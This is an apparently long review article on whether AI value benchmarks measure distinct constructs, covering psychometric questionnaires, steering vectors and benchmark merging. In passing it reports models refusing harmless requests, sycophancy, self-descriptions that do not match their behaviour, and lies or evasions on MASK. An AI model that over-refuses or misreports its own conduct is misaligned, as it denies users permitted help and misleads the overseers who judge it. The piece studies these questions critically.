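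The researchers then compared specificity, relevance and active listening, three metrics with similar aims but different definitions. These changed the rankings more often, and the researchers concluded that definitions are the main source of disagreement between benchmarks. Both findings fit the view that using one name is harmless when the definitions match.

The contrast is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The empathy comparison had only four sources of answers, while the other comparison also used sets of nine and ten models, which leave more room for rankings to differ. On the same four sources, the three differently defined metrics gave the same ranking except for the order of GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, which both scored .90 on specificity. Even in the set of ten models, the correlations between the rankings were .85 to .95. Specificity, relevance and active listening may partly be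 different names for one general impression of quality, which would be a jangle.

Agreement on rank also doesn't make the scores interchangeable. When Sprigler and colleagues replaced an old judge model with a newer one, empathy scores for the same answers fell substantially. A chatbot that gets an empathy score of 8 from one judge isn't necessarily more empathetic than one that gets a 7 from another.

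### What a benchmark with a broad name should report

One reply to all these examples is that broad words are supposed to cover several things. A school gives one grade for English although reading and spelling are different skills, and an index can be useful even if its parts are unrelated. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of benchmarks treat their subject as a composite, and they accept that combining measures helps when no single one is adequate. By this reasoning, "honesty" may rightly include not lying and disclosing a leaked solution.

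The reply justifies using the broad word, but not reporting a total without explaining it. The total on the Social Sycophancy Scale is the average of its eight items. Suppose one chatbot scores 2 for uncritical agreement, 2 for obsequiousness and 5 for excitement, while another scores 4, 2 and 2. Both totals are 2.75, although the first chatbot is lively and often disagrees with the user, while the second is flat and usually agrees.

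The reviews' recommendations, together with the cases above, suggest that a benchmark with a broad name should report:

- **The definition**, including what it leaves out. Yu and colleagues add that a safety benchmark should also state whose values decide what counts as harm.
- **A separate score for each part**, as Bean and colleagues recommend.
- **The rule for combining the parts**, including their weights and whether a model must succeed on all of them at once.
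- **The judge**, whether human or model, with the version and instructions. Solanke wants a standard register of such details for every metric.
- **The treatment of evasions, refusals and missing answers.**

For MASK, the last item would mean reporting the percentages of honest statements, lies, evasions and cases without a belief. The paper's full results list only the first two for each model, so a reader can't tell how often Llama 3.2 1B avoided the question and how often it had no stable belief to contradict.

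## Do value questionnaires keep their meaning when language models answer them?

Many of the value names in AI benchmarks come from questionnaires that psychologists tested on people. Even with a precise definition and scoring rule, such a questionnaire may not measure the same construct in a language model. Psychologists average a person's answers to several items because those answers correlate among people. If models' answers don't correlate, it is unclear what the average measures.

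A questionnaire keeps its meaning across groups if it has measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain this with a simple model of one item:

answer = α + λ × trait + noise,

where α is the item's baseline level of agreement and λ is its loading, or how strongly the answer depends on the trait. A questionnaire is invariant if people and models with the same level of the trait give the same distribution of answers. Without invariance, a person and a model can get equal scores for different reasons.

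Sühr and colleagues used a questionnaire with an item about being inventive, which belongs to the trait of open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was .60, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in the answers. When GPT-4 answered the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was .25, so the trait explained about 6% of the variance. The item's loadings on the other four traits were also below .30, the level at which Sühr and colleagues consider a loading high.

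### From no structure to a different structure

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, compared whole questionnaires in this way. They gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people in Britain, and to each of three GPT models about 400 times. One questionnaire covers six broad traits, including honesty-humility, and the other covers dark traits such as sadistic cruelty.

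The people's answers to the first questionnaire formed plausible factors, though the expected six-factor model fitted them only moderately well. Fitting that six-factor model to GPT-3.5's answers gave impossible factor correlations above 1, and fitting it to GPT-4's gave no solution. When Peereboom and colleagues searched for factors without specifying a structure in advance, they found mostly arbitrary ones. The first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded items, whatever trait they belonged to. The two models' answers to the dark-trait items had too little in common for a factor analysis, and GPT-4 Turbo answered some items identically every time.

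These problems would not have been visible from average scores alone. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its cruelty scores correlated positively with its honesty-humility scores (+.40), whereas the correlation among people was negative (−.33). GPT-4's correlation was also negative (−.22), so a researcher who checked only the correlations between averages might have accepted both questionnaires as valid for that model.

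Each sample in both studies consisted of repeated answers from one model. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be more like an individual than a population. If one person answered a questionnaire 400 times, the answers would vary mainly with mood and carelessness, so psychologists would not expect six personality traits to emerge from them. The missing structure may therefore reflect how the researchers sampled the answers as well as what the models are like.

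Later studies compared many models and did find structure. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including values, empathy and well-being. One component explained 47.1% of the differences between models. It correlated above .50, in absolute value, with 32 of the 45 questionnaire scores, including those for empathy (.95), mindfulness (.94) and the need for closure (.91).

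Models that scored high on this component agreed more readily with statements about inner experience and less readily with socially desirable ones. But ratings of the items' content explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items tracked the component. The method also favoured a broad result, because Plisiecki and colleagues reduced each questionnaire to one score, along the main direction in which the models' answers differed, and so left out finer distinctions within it. Even so, anyone who reports a model's empathy and need for closure as separate findings may be reporting the same response habit twice.

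*Do LLMs Have Values?* reaches the more favourable conclusion that models have a stable value system. It places 106 models and about 95,000 people in one space defined by Schwartz's ten values. The models cluster at the edge of the human range, and 11 of 21 representative models varied less from query to query than people vary within any country. This is good evidence that the answers are stable, but using the same ten dimensions for both groups assumes that each survey question reflects the same value in a model as in a person, which is the disputed point.

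### A questionnaire written for models

Human traits may be the wrong terms for describing models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this explanation with a questionnaire about things that language models do. It covers 12 tendencies, such as refusing harmless requests and agreeing too readily with users. Each tendency has 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and five scenarios with four options each, for 300 items in all. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

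The answers to the 240 statements produced five factors, and Contreras kept 100 items to measure them. The factors were largely unrelated to the Big Five. Cronbach's alpha was at least .930 for each, and the factors were almost the same in the first 15 runs as in the last 15. They also mostly reappeared when he left out one developer at a time.

Contreras then compared these self-reports with behaviour. Each model answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times, which gave 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five properties, and three judge models rated all of them. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models:

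| Factor | A high score describes a model that | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | Stays in scope and withholds judgment | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | Is original and opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
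| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| **Mean** | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

The models' self-reports barely correlated with people's ratings of them, with a mean correlation of .09 (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). People's ratings were noisy, with reliabilities from .31 to .62, but four of the five correlations were still between −.18 and .26 after correcting for noise. Guardedness is the most informative case because people rated it most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was far below the average model's, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

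Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation rose to .71 after correction, though the interval for the uncorrected figure included zero. Self-reported verbosity also barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (.12).

With only 25 models, the result for any one factor is uncertain. For guardedness, the interval runs from −.49 to .16. Twenty prompts may also be too few to reveal a tendency such as caution. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a moderate link on average than against a link for any particular factor.

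### Why consistent answers were not enough

The 16 guardedness items have an alpha of .936, which implies an average correlation of about .48 between items. Models that agreed with one statement about being guarded therefore tended to agree with the others. Anything that leads a model to describe itself consistently will have this effect, whether or not the description is true. Checking whether it is true requires evidence of how the model behaves.

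*From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin's (2027) review of psychological research on language models, describes another way alpha can mislead. Developers train models to be agreeable, so a model may endorse almost every desirable statement. This makes the items correlate and raises alpha, even if the items were meant to measure separate traits. This tendency can't fully explain Contreras's results, since he found five factors and guardedness was nearly unrelated to the other four.

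Alpha also doesn't measure whether the result depends on the type of question. In Contreras's study, each alpha came from the statements alone. The statements and the scenarios covered the same 12 tendencies but ranked the models in unrelated orders (mean correlation −.07).

A judge model can be a poor check on self-report, as the responsiveness results show. Self-reports correlated .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. A researcher using only judges would probably have concluded that the responsiveness scale worked. Language models produced both the self-descriptions and the judges' ratings, and they may have learned similar ideas of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Averaging several judges removes their individual biases but not those they share. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't weaken the agreement between self-reports and judges.

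This evidence is only suggestive. The difference between .53 and .18 was barely significant (p = .042) in a single test. Contreras also checked whether one shared property could explain all three sets of scores. If it did, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings would be at least the product of the other two correlations, .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed .18 is lower, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance.

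### Sexism, racism and morality

Jung, Lutz and colleagues reported a similar gap for established tests designed for humans in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (October 2025). They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations, and paired each with a practical task. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on everyday moral dilemmas.

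Scores on the questionnaires correlated with each other much as they do in people. Sexism correlated .47 with racism, benevolent sexism (the belief that women need men's protection) correlated .43 with the authority foundation, and hostile sexism correlated −.37 with fairness. Jung and colleagues count this as convergent validity. The evidence is weak because the 95% interval for the .47 correlation runs from roughly 0 to .78. All these scores also come from rating scales, so the shared format could produce some of the agreement.

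Questionnaire scores matched the models' behavior in the tasks much less closely, with correlations that were negative or weakly positive. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models with lower questionnaire scores tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but used many words about warmth in letters for women, which can hurt an applicant's chances.

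Jung and colleagues suggest two reasons. A blunt item, such as one stating that women are too easily offended, may trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. Rating scales may also distort the answers. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items. However, the study used only one task for each construct, and counting gendered words in letters may be a poor measure of sexism.

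### Scoring free text

Two projects have tried to build better measures of values. Generative Psychometrics for Values, which Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) present in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, replaces rating scales with free text:

1. The model under test answers open questions that invite it to express values.
2. A second model breaks the answers into short statements of opinion, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights.
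3. A third model, ValueLlama, judges whether each statement is relevant to a value. If it is, the statement's score is the probability that it supports the value minus the probability that it opposes it.
4. The researchers average the scores for each value.

Across 17 models, neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle correlated positively and distant ones negatively, as the theory predicts. An ordinary questionnaire and ValueBench gave almost entirely positive correlations, probably because some models tend to agree with everything. Ye and colleagues also compared pairs of values from different theories that should be related:

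| Pair | Questionnaire | ValueBench | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance and discomfort with ambiguity | .09 | −.17 | .65 |
| Individualism and self-direction | .21 | −.38 | .61 |
| Indulgence and hedonism | .30 | −.30 | .65 |
| Concern for others and benevolence | .22 | .79 | .38 |

The top row shows the apparent jangle from ValueBench. The strong correlation across its original six models disappeared with 17 models, so it was probably due to chance in a small sample.

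The free-text results may partly come from the scoring model. ValueLlama learned during training which values go together, and Ye and colleagues suggest that this helps it produce the expected pattern. If it learned that kindness and power conflict, it may mark a kind statement as opposing power even when the statement has nothing to do with power. Evidence from people is also weak. In 791 blogs, the scores for Schwartz's four broad groups of values correlated only .04 to .09 with those from an established word-counting method.

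The free-text scores were also more accurate at predicting which models were safer (85.6%, compared with 67.8% for ValueBench and 56.7% for the questionnaire). But the free-text prompts in this test came from the same collection as the safety benchmark, which may explain some of the advantage.

This method partly tests whether values are distinct, because it checks that conflicting values separate. It doesn't show that neighbouring values can be told apart. Ye and colleagues treat the correlation of .65 between uncertainty avoidance and discomfort with ambiguity as a success, but anyone checking for redundancy would want to know how high it rises after correction for noise.

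### Choosing items by people's measured values

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) starts from 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, an online forum or an advice column. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each. About 46 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts and completed a Schwartz questionnaire. A reply became an item for a value if its ratings correlated at least .30 with people's scores on that value. Models then rate the same replies.

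The advantage is that nobody has to guess which value a text expresses. When Han and colleagues checked samples from two existing value datasets against people's measured values, only 5% and 10% of the items matched their labels.

Their own rule may let in some bad items, though. They tested 520 replies against ten values, or 5,200 combinations, and 549 passed, counting both positive and negative correlations. With 46 raters, two unrelated sets of scores correlate at .30 or more in either direction about 4% of the time, so roughly 220 combinations would pass by chance alone.

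Across 44 models, answers to the items for each value were consistent, with Cronbach's alpha ranging from .76 for tradition to .96 for power. The correlations with people's scores are evidence that the items relate to the right value in people. Neither result shows whether the values are distinct from each other. A reply can count towards two values, which would make their scores agree even if the values were separate.

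Han and colleagues tested this more directly by telling GPT-4o to hold one value at a time and measuring how its scores changed. When they asked for universalism, power, hedonism or self-direction, the score for that value rose most. But when they asked for benevolence, its score rose by only 0.11, while security rose by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. The benevolence score may also have had little room to rise, or some of the security items may measure concern for others.

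### Is the fault in the human test or in its format?

Sühr and colleagues call using human tests on AI an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing is being measured. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. A trait such as anxiety may not exist in a model, and even if it does, researchers calibrated the test items on people. Sühr and colleagues want new tests based on how models actually differ. They accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, as long as nobody treats the rankings as measurements of human traits.

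Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, argue instead that earlier studies used the wrong questions in the wrong setting. Because broad traits predict specific acts poorly even in people, with correlations rarely above .20, the researchers asked 11 models about their intentions in a particular task, such as whether they meant to turn over cards carefully in a game of risk.

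When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behaviour correlated .40 on average for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty (here, calibrated confidence), similar to the correlation in people. The Big Five traits that best predicted behaviour correlated with it at only .06 to .07. In separate conversations, the correlation between answers and behaviour persisted for some tasks but fell sharply for sycophancy. On a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, the same-conversation correlation was −.59, with stronger intentions to avoid bias going with more stereotyped answers.

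The .40 correlation is weaker support for self-reports than it appears. In a shared conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it responds to, so it may simply be staying consistent with them. The correlations were also calculated within one model, across different settings and instructions, whereas Contreras compared different models, so both results can be true.

Contreras's questionnaire was about AI behaviour and still failed, which suggests that replacing human constructs isn't enough. The disagreement between his statements and scenarios suggests that format matters a great deal. So does an experiment Lin describes, in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. But a better format won't help if models lack the trait being measured. Lin proposes redefining each human construct so that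 it keeps its role in psychological theory but allows for the different mechanisms in a model.

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a format that prevents models from agreeing with everything. People and models sort the same 140 statements into a fixed distribution, so ranking one higher means ranking another lower. But forced ranking also affects the correlations between value scores. If ten scores always add up to the same total and have equal variances, their average correlation must be −1/9 (−.11) for any group of respondents. Overlapping values may therefore look more distinct than they are.

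### What "the same value" can mean in words and actions

The claim that a model's self-reported caution and its cautious behaviour are the same value could mean that models which report more caution than others also act more cautiously. Contreras found no sign of this for guardedness. The claim could also mean that prompts which make a given model report more caution also make it act more cautiously. Kocielnik and colleagues found links of this kind for some behaviours.

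The claim could instead be about priorities. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) has people complete a Schwartz questionnaire and then choose what to do in more than 100 everyday scenarios. It correlates each person's scores for the ten values with how often that person chooses each one. Models could do well on this comparison even if their self-reports were useless for telling them apart. If every model puts benevolence first and power last, both in its answers and in its choices, each model's correlation will be high, but the model that claims the most benevolence may not be the one that acts on it most often.

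The strongest version of the claim is that one property of the model causes both its answers and its actions. Testing this requires an experiment, such as training a model to act more cautiously and checking whether its self-description changes, then training it to describe itself as more cautious and checking whether its actions change. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can alter models in ways they could never alter people. If training changes what a model says about its caution but not what it does, the questionnaire score and the behavior score need different names.

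## Are named values separate inside a model?

Researchers can also run such experiments without retraining a model, by changing its internal calculations while it produces an answer. If increasing a model's caution always increased its prudence by the same amount, that would be evidence that the two names refer to one property. Most of this work uses fairly small open models, because outsiders can't inspect the internals of the leading commercial ones.

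### How a value becomes a vector

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. In Qwen2.5 7B, each list has 3,584 numbers. To find a value vector, researchers run the model on examples that express the value and examples that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

value vector = mean activation (value expressed) − mean activation (value not expressed).

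Whatever the two sets of examples have in common should cancel out, leaving the direction in which they differ.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and kind sentences averaged (3, 1) while neutral ones averaged (1, 1). The vector for kindness would be the difference between these averages, (2, 0), which points along the first number. Projection measures how far a new activation lies in that direction, so a sentence at (5, 4) would score 5 for kindness. Steering adds a multiple of the vector while the model runs, which could move (5, 4) to (7, 4). Ablation removes the part along the vector, leaving (0, 4). Projection can only reveal correlations, but steering and ablation are experiments that show how the model's output changes.

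Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, extracted vectors for Schwartz's ten values from models' replies to real user queries. Steering Qwen2.5 7B with a value's vector raised the model's score for that value on a Schwartz questionnaire by an average of 1.86 points on a six-point scale. Steering towards power also led to more power-seeking choices in text adventures, and steering towards benevolence led to fewer. Steering with one vector can therefore change both a model's answers and its actions, but this doesn't show that the vector contains only the value it is named after.

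### Moral, grammatical and economic value

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models separate moral goodness, correct grammar and price. They started with 17 sentences about actions ranging from selling counterfeit cancer drugs to donating a kidney to a stranger. They wrote four versions of each, with more and more grammatical errors, which gave 68 sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently. In a second set of 68, they instead added a cheap or expensive object to the scene, such as a $25 or $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist.

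One group of people rated the first set of sentences for morality and another rated it for grammar. Their ratings correlated only .05. Qwen2.5 7B's own ratings of morality and grammar correlated .46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 for grammar to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children, and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water in villages. The correlation was .39 in the much larger Qwen2.5 72B and .40 in Gemma 3 27B.

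The effect was asymmetric. The moral ratings from Qwen2.5 7B correlated .97 with people's moral ratings and only .05 with their grammar ratings. Its grammar ratings correlated .74 with people's grammar ratings but also .43 with their moral ratings. Morality and grammar are therefore not one property in this model, or both sets of ratings would mix the two. The pattern is closer to the halo effect that Thorndike found in ratings of teachers. A judge model with this fault could give benchmark scores for ethics and writing quality that are more alike than they should be.

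Cho and colleagues found no entangled ratings in large commercial models, and the grammar ratings from the open model Qwen3 32B correlated only .04 with people's moral ratings. For GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, the correlation was also low for grammar (.09) but was .46 for price. Entanglement was almost unrelated to model size but fairly consistent within model families, so small models' confusion of these values probably isn't simply due to a lack of room to store them separately. The internal entanglement also appeared in models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Cho and colleagues suspect that it comes from the many uses of "good" in ordinary text.

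Rarity explains little of the link between moral and grammar ratings. The link could arise if immoral and ungrammatical sentences were both rare and models gave low ratings to anything unexpected. To check this, the researchers measured perplexity, which is higher for text that a model treats as less probable. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity correlated −.59 with grammar ratings but only −.15 with moral ratings. The link between the two ratings remained after they controlled for perplexity. (The paper prints the partial correlation as .0491, but its other figures imply about .47.) It also remained, at .40, in a new set of sentences with similar perplexity at every level of grammar.

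The evidence on price is weaker. Price ratings from Qwen2.5 7B correlated .73 with its moral ratings and only .24 with actual prices, but nobody collected human price ratings for comparison. The scale also ran from about $0 to over $1,000,000, so even a $7,500 watch belongs near the bottom. With so little room to separate the objects, irrelevant details could easily affect the ratings.

Cho and colleagues then tested whether the morality vector caused the confusion. Ordinary ablation did not work reliably, so they used a "double ablation" that reverses the direction, turning (5, 4) into (−5, 4) in the earlier example. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and actual prices from .20 to .55 at the best layer. Grammar ratings also improved in the middle layers, while ratings of unrelated properties, such as animal size, did not change consistently. This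 is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the other judgments. The size of the improvement is less certain, since .55 is the best result from many layers.

### Do value vectors form Schwartz's circle?

Schwartz's values are a harder test, because even people's answers don't separate neighbouring values well. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, examined 20 values, the 19 from Schwartz's refined theory plus objectivity. They assembled 26,428 examples, nearly all from a collection of arguments that annotators had labelled with values. Each example has a question, an answer that expresses the value and a neutral answer, usually written by a language model. The comparison with the circle had four steps:

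1. Extract a vector for each value from a sample of 200 examples.
2. Subtract the average of all 20 vectors, so that features common to every value don't make them look alike.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of each of the 190 pairs of vectors.
4. Correlate these similarities with the ones the circle predicts. With 20 values spaced 18° apart, two values that are k steps apart should have a similarity of cos(k × 18°), which is .95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites.

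The researchers compared seven ways of extracting the vectors. The table gives their results for Qwen3.5 9B, before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The last column shows how much steering the untuned model increased its choice of the answer that expressed the value, in percentage points:

| Method | Source of the vector | Agreement with circle, before tuning | Agreement, after tuning | Steering gain |
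|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Average difference between simpler features derived from activations | .51 | .33 | 10.0 |
| CAA | Average difference between activations | .46 | .24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | Average difference, applied as a rotation | .40 | .20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | A classifier that separates the two kinds of answer | .27 | .21 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | Training on preferred and rejected answers | .12 | −.01 | 8.9 |
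| OPT | Training to make the value's answer more probable | .11 | .06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | An approximation of one training step | .03 | −.06 | 5.5 |
| No steering | Average activation for the value's answers | .22 | .13 | – |

The best correlation, .51, is moderate, although human answers don't form a perfect circle either. The reported significance levels are also too optimistic, because they were calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, but each vector appears in 19 of them. Agreement increased with model size within the Qwen3.5 family, from .25 for the smallest model to .46 for the 9B model with CAA. Agreement fell after instruction tuning for every method, so the best match comes from a base model, which few people use as a chatbot.

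### Why the extraction method matters

OPT and SphericalSteer increased the choice of the right answers by almost the same amount, but only SphericalSteer's vectors formed something like Schwartz's circle. Researchers who each used only one of these methods could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model has that structure, and successful steering can't show who is right. The first four methods have the advantage of starting from where the model's activations lie, whereas the next three look for any change that produces the desired output. But preferring a method because its vectors form the expected circle would assume that the model has that structure.

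Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason why different vectors can have the same effect. For a small intervention,

change in output ≈ α × J × v,

where v is the vector, α is the strength of the steering and J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to changes in the activation. If J × v₀ = 0 for some other direction v₀, adding v₀ to v makes no difference to the output. The vectors v and v + v₀ then steer the model identically but point in different directions, so the output can't reveal which one the model "really" uses.

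They tested this on two models and five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, by comparing average-difference vectors with vectors from principal component analysis. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −.54 to .32, but their effects on the models' replies differed by no more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Two vectors that hardly affected the replies would also have similar effects, so the result is convincing only where both clearly affected them.

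Han and colleagues extracted two vectors for each Schwartz value, one from replies to ordinary queries and one from replies to the same queries with an instruction to prioritise the value. They took the part of the instructed vector perpendicular to the ordinary one. In Qwen2.5 7B, this part alone raised questionnaire scores by an average of 1.31 points. Two perpendicular directions can therefore both raise the score for the same named value.

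The instruction also shifted all ten vectors in a similar direction (average cosine similarity .48). Han and colleagues attribute this method effect to a general tendency to follow instructions. Using only instructed vectors would therefore make benevolence and power look more alike than they are.

When the researchers kept only the direction shared by each value's two vectors, the results matched Schwartz's four broad groups fairly well (R² of about .6 to .7), even in an instruction-tuned model. The parts that differed did not form the circle. By the reasoning behind Campbell and Fiske's matrix, this agreement between two methods is better evidence than a result from one. But the methods were not fully independent, because both sets of vectors came from the same model's replies and the same judge model decided which replies expressed a value.

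### What happens to the other values

If the vectors reflect Schwartz's theory, steering towards one value should strengthen its neighbours and weaken its opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this by steering towards each of the 20 values and measuring the effect on the other 19. They adjusted for how large each vector's effects were overall and how easy each value was to raise. The first four methods in the table produced roughly the expected pattern, but BiPO, OPT and COLD-Steer did not. On Llama 3.1 8B, those three tended to raise opposing values more than neighbouring ones. A developer who checked only the target value would miss these side effects.

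Across 14 combinations of method and model, side effects tended to follow the circle more closely when the vectors did (correlation .84). The gain on the target value predicted how well the side effects followed the circle almost as well (.78), so it is unclear how much the vectors' geometry adds. The study held back only about 20 test questions per value, so its estimates of how any one value affects another are very uncertain.

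Steering a model along one dimension of culture can also move it along another. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) steered three small models along two axes from the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Steering along one axis moved the models 72% to 81% as far along the other. The two axes correlate at .474 across countries, so the models may have learned the link from human text.

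Adding a description of the target country's values to the prompt reduced the figure for one model from 72% to 53%, so how tightly two values appear linked depends partly on the intervention. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found that steering a model towards two opposed Schwartz values at once can favour one of them. For example, conformity tended to dominate hedonism.

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, studied the side effects of prompting and training through models' ratings instead of their activations. Models rated actions in everyday scenes before and after an intervention, such as seeing examples of decisions that suppress hedonism. The researchers calculated how much each of Schwartz's ten values changed in each case, and then how strongly these changes correlated:

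tax = √(sum of squared correlations between changes in different values / 10).

The sum counts each of the 45 pairs twice, so it covers 90 correlations, and the tax is three times the typical correlation. Published scores run from about .09 to .16, so the typical correlation was only .03 to .05.

The tax was also barely related to how well the intervention worked. In one condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's hedonism score moved .83 in the intended direction with a tax of .13, while GPT-4o mini's moved only .02 with a tax of .14. Chen and Shen give no baseline for how much the changes would correlate without an intervention, so some of the tax may be ordinary variation in the answers.

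They also trained Qwen3 4B to give less weight to power. Training on preferred and rejected answers produced an average gain of .09 and a tax of .135. Training on example answers alone produced no gain (−.01) and a slightly lower tax of .118. In the paper's discussion, they describe the second method as achieving more, which these averages contradict.

Conformity, tradition and security often had the highest tax, which Chen and Shen see as a sign of Schwartz's circle, where the three are neighbours. But a value's tax is a total, so it doesn't show which other values changed with it, and Chen and Shen also report that many of the strongest links were between distant values. The study is therefore weak evidence for the circle, and its low correlations are compatible with most values changing nearly independently.

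### From close vectors to shared constructs

Two value vectors can be close because they were built from some of the same examples. An argument for cheaper insulin, for instance, might be labelled with both caring and equality. Using it to build both vectors pulls them together, even if the model treats the two values quite differently. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured examples with a single label, agreement with the circle fell from .51 to .31 for SAS and from .46 to .32 for CAA. About half of the examples in this version still had several labels. Agreement also fell for the model's unsteered activations, from .22 to .12, so the different mix of examples may explain some of the drop for SAS and CAA.

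Exact wording seems to matter less. Paraphrasing every question and answer left CAA's agreement at .46 and lowered SAS's only to .44. But a paraphrase keeps the topic, so two values that often come up in arguments about healthcare could still have similar vectors. Text embeddings of questionnaires have the same weakness. So does the test of side effects, because its questions come from the same collection of arguments.

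How close two values appear can also depend on which layer of the model researchers examine. Cho and colleagues projected the same sentences onto the moral and economic vectors of Qwen2.5 7B, and the two sets of projections correlated at +.37 in an early layer and −.80 in a middle one. Depending on the layer, someone who examined only one could conclude that the model links moral goodness with high prices or that it treats them as opposites.

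Separate vectors don't guarantee separate behaviour. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that varied in voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, and found that most features responded to only one of these concepts. But steering the main feature for one concept often changed several others too. They tested only two small models, and none of the concepts was a value in Schwartz's sense. Still, if steering can't isolate tense in simple artificial sentences, perpendicular vectors for caution and prudence wouldn't show that a developer could change one without the other.

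Researchers could better test whether caution and prudence are separate by drawing examples of each from a wide range of topics and extracting the vectors with more than one method. They would then steer the model with each vector in tasks where accepting a small risk is prudent. If the caution vector made the model refuse the risk and the prudence vector made it accept, that would be strong evidence that the model represents the two separately.

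## Should values that rise and fall together be merged?

Suppose benchmarks for caution and prudence rank models almost identically, and nobody has run the steering experiment that might separate the two. Anyone who publishes an overall score still has to decide whether to count them as one value or two.

### How duplicates change a ranking

The main argument for merging is about weights. A plain average gives every benchmark an equal share, so a property with three benchmarks gets three shares. In this invented example, caution, prudence and risk awareness are three names for one property, and scores run from 0 to 100:

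| | Caution | Prudence | Risk awareness | Honesty | Fairness | Average of all five | Average after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 89 | 89 | 60 | 60 | 78 | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 71 | 69 | 80 | 80 | 74 | 76.7 |

Model A leads by 4 points in the average of all five scores. If the evaluator first averages the three duplicates into one score, which is 90 for A and 70 for B, then B leads by 6.7 points. The ranking reverses because the shared property makes up 60% of the first average but only a third of the second. With two duplicates instead of three, the models would tie at 75, and each duplicate beyond the second would increase A's lead. A developer with a very cautious model could therefore move it up the ranking by releasing another caution benchmark under a new name.

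Merging the three scores by averaging them uses all three instead of discarding two. If each score has a reliability of .70 and their errors are unrelated, the average has a reliability of about .88.

Duplicate measures can also affect real rankings. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 51 models on 12 benchmarks of the spatial skills that robots need. Two pairs of benchmarks gave very similar rankings within each pair, with correlations of .88 and .86. Replacing each pair with its mean moved 22 of the 51 models by three or more places. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight places, while GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at the pointing tasks in one of the pairs, rose nine.

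Any change of weights changes some models' ranks, so the 22 would be more informative if compared with the result of merging two pairs of unrelated properties. Navasardyan and Davtyan also don't present the new ranking as the correct one, because merging is a choice. Merging removes weight that a property got by accident, but it doesn't show how much weight the property should have.

### Scores that point in opposite directions

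Two scores can also be negatively correlated, and then averaging them cancels out much of what they share. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the levels of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. The refusal benchmarks HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at .89 with each other, but at −.77 and −.67 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. These three correlations average −.18. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score raises the average to .78.

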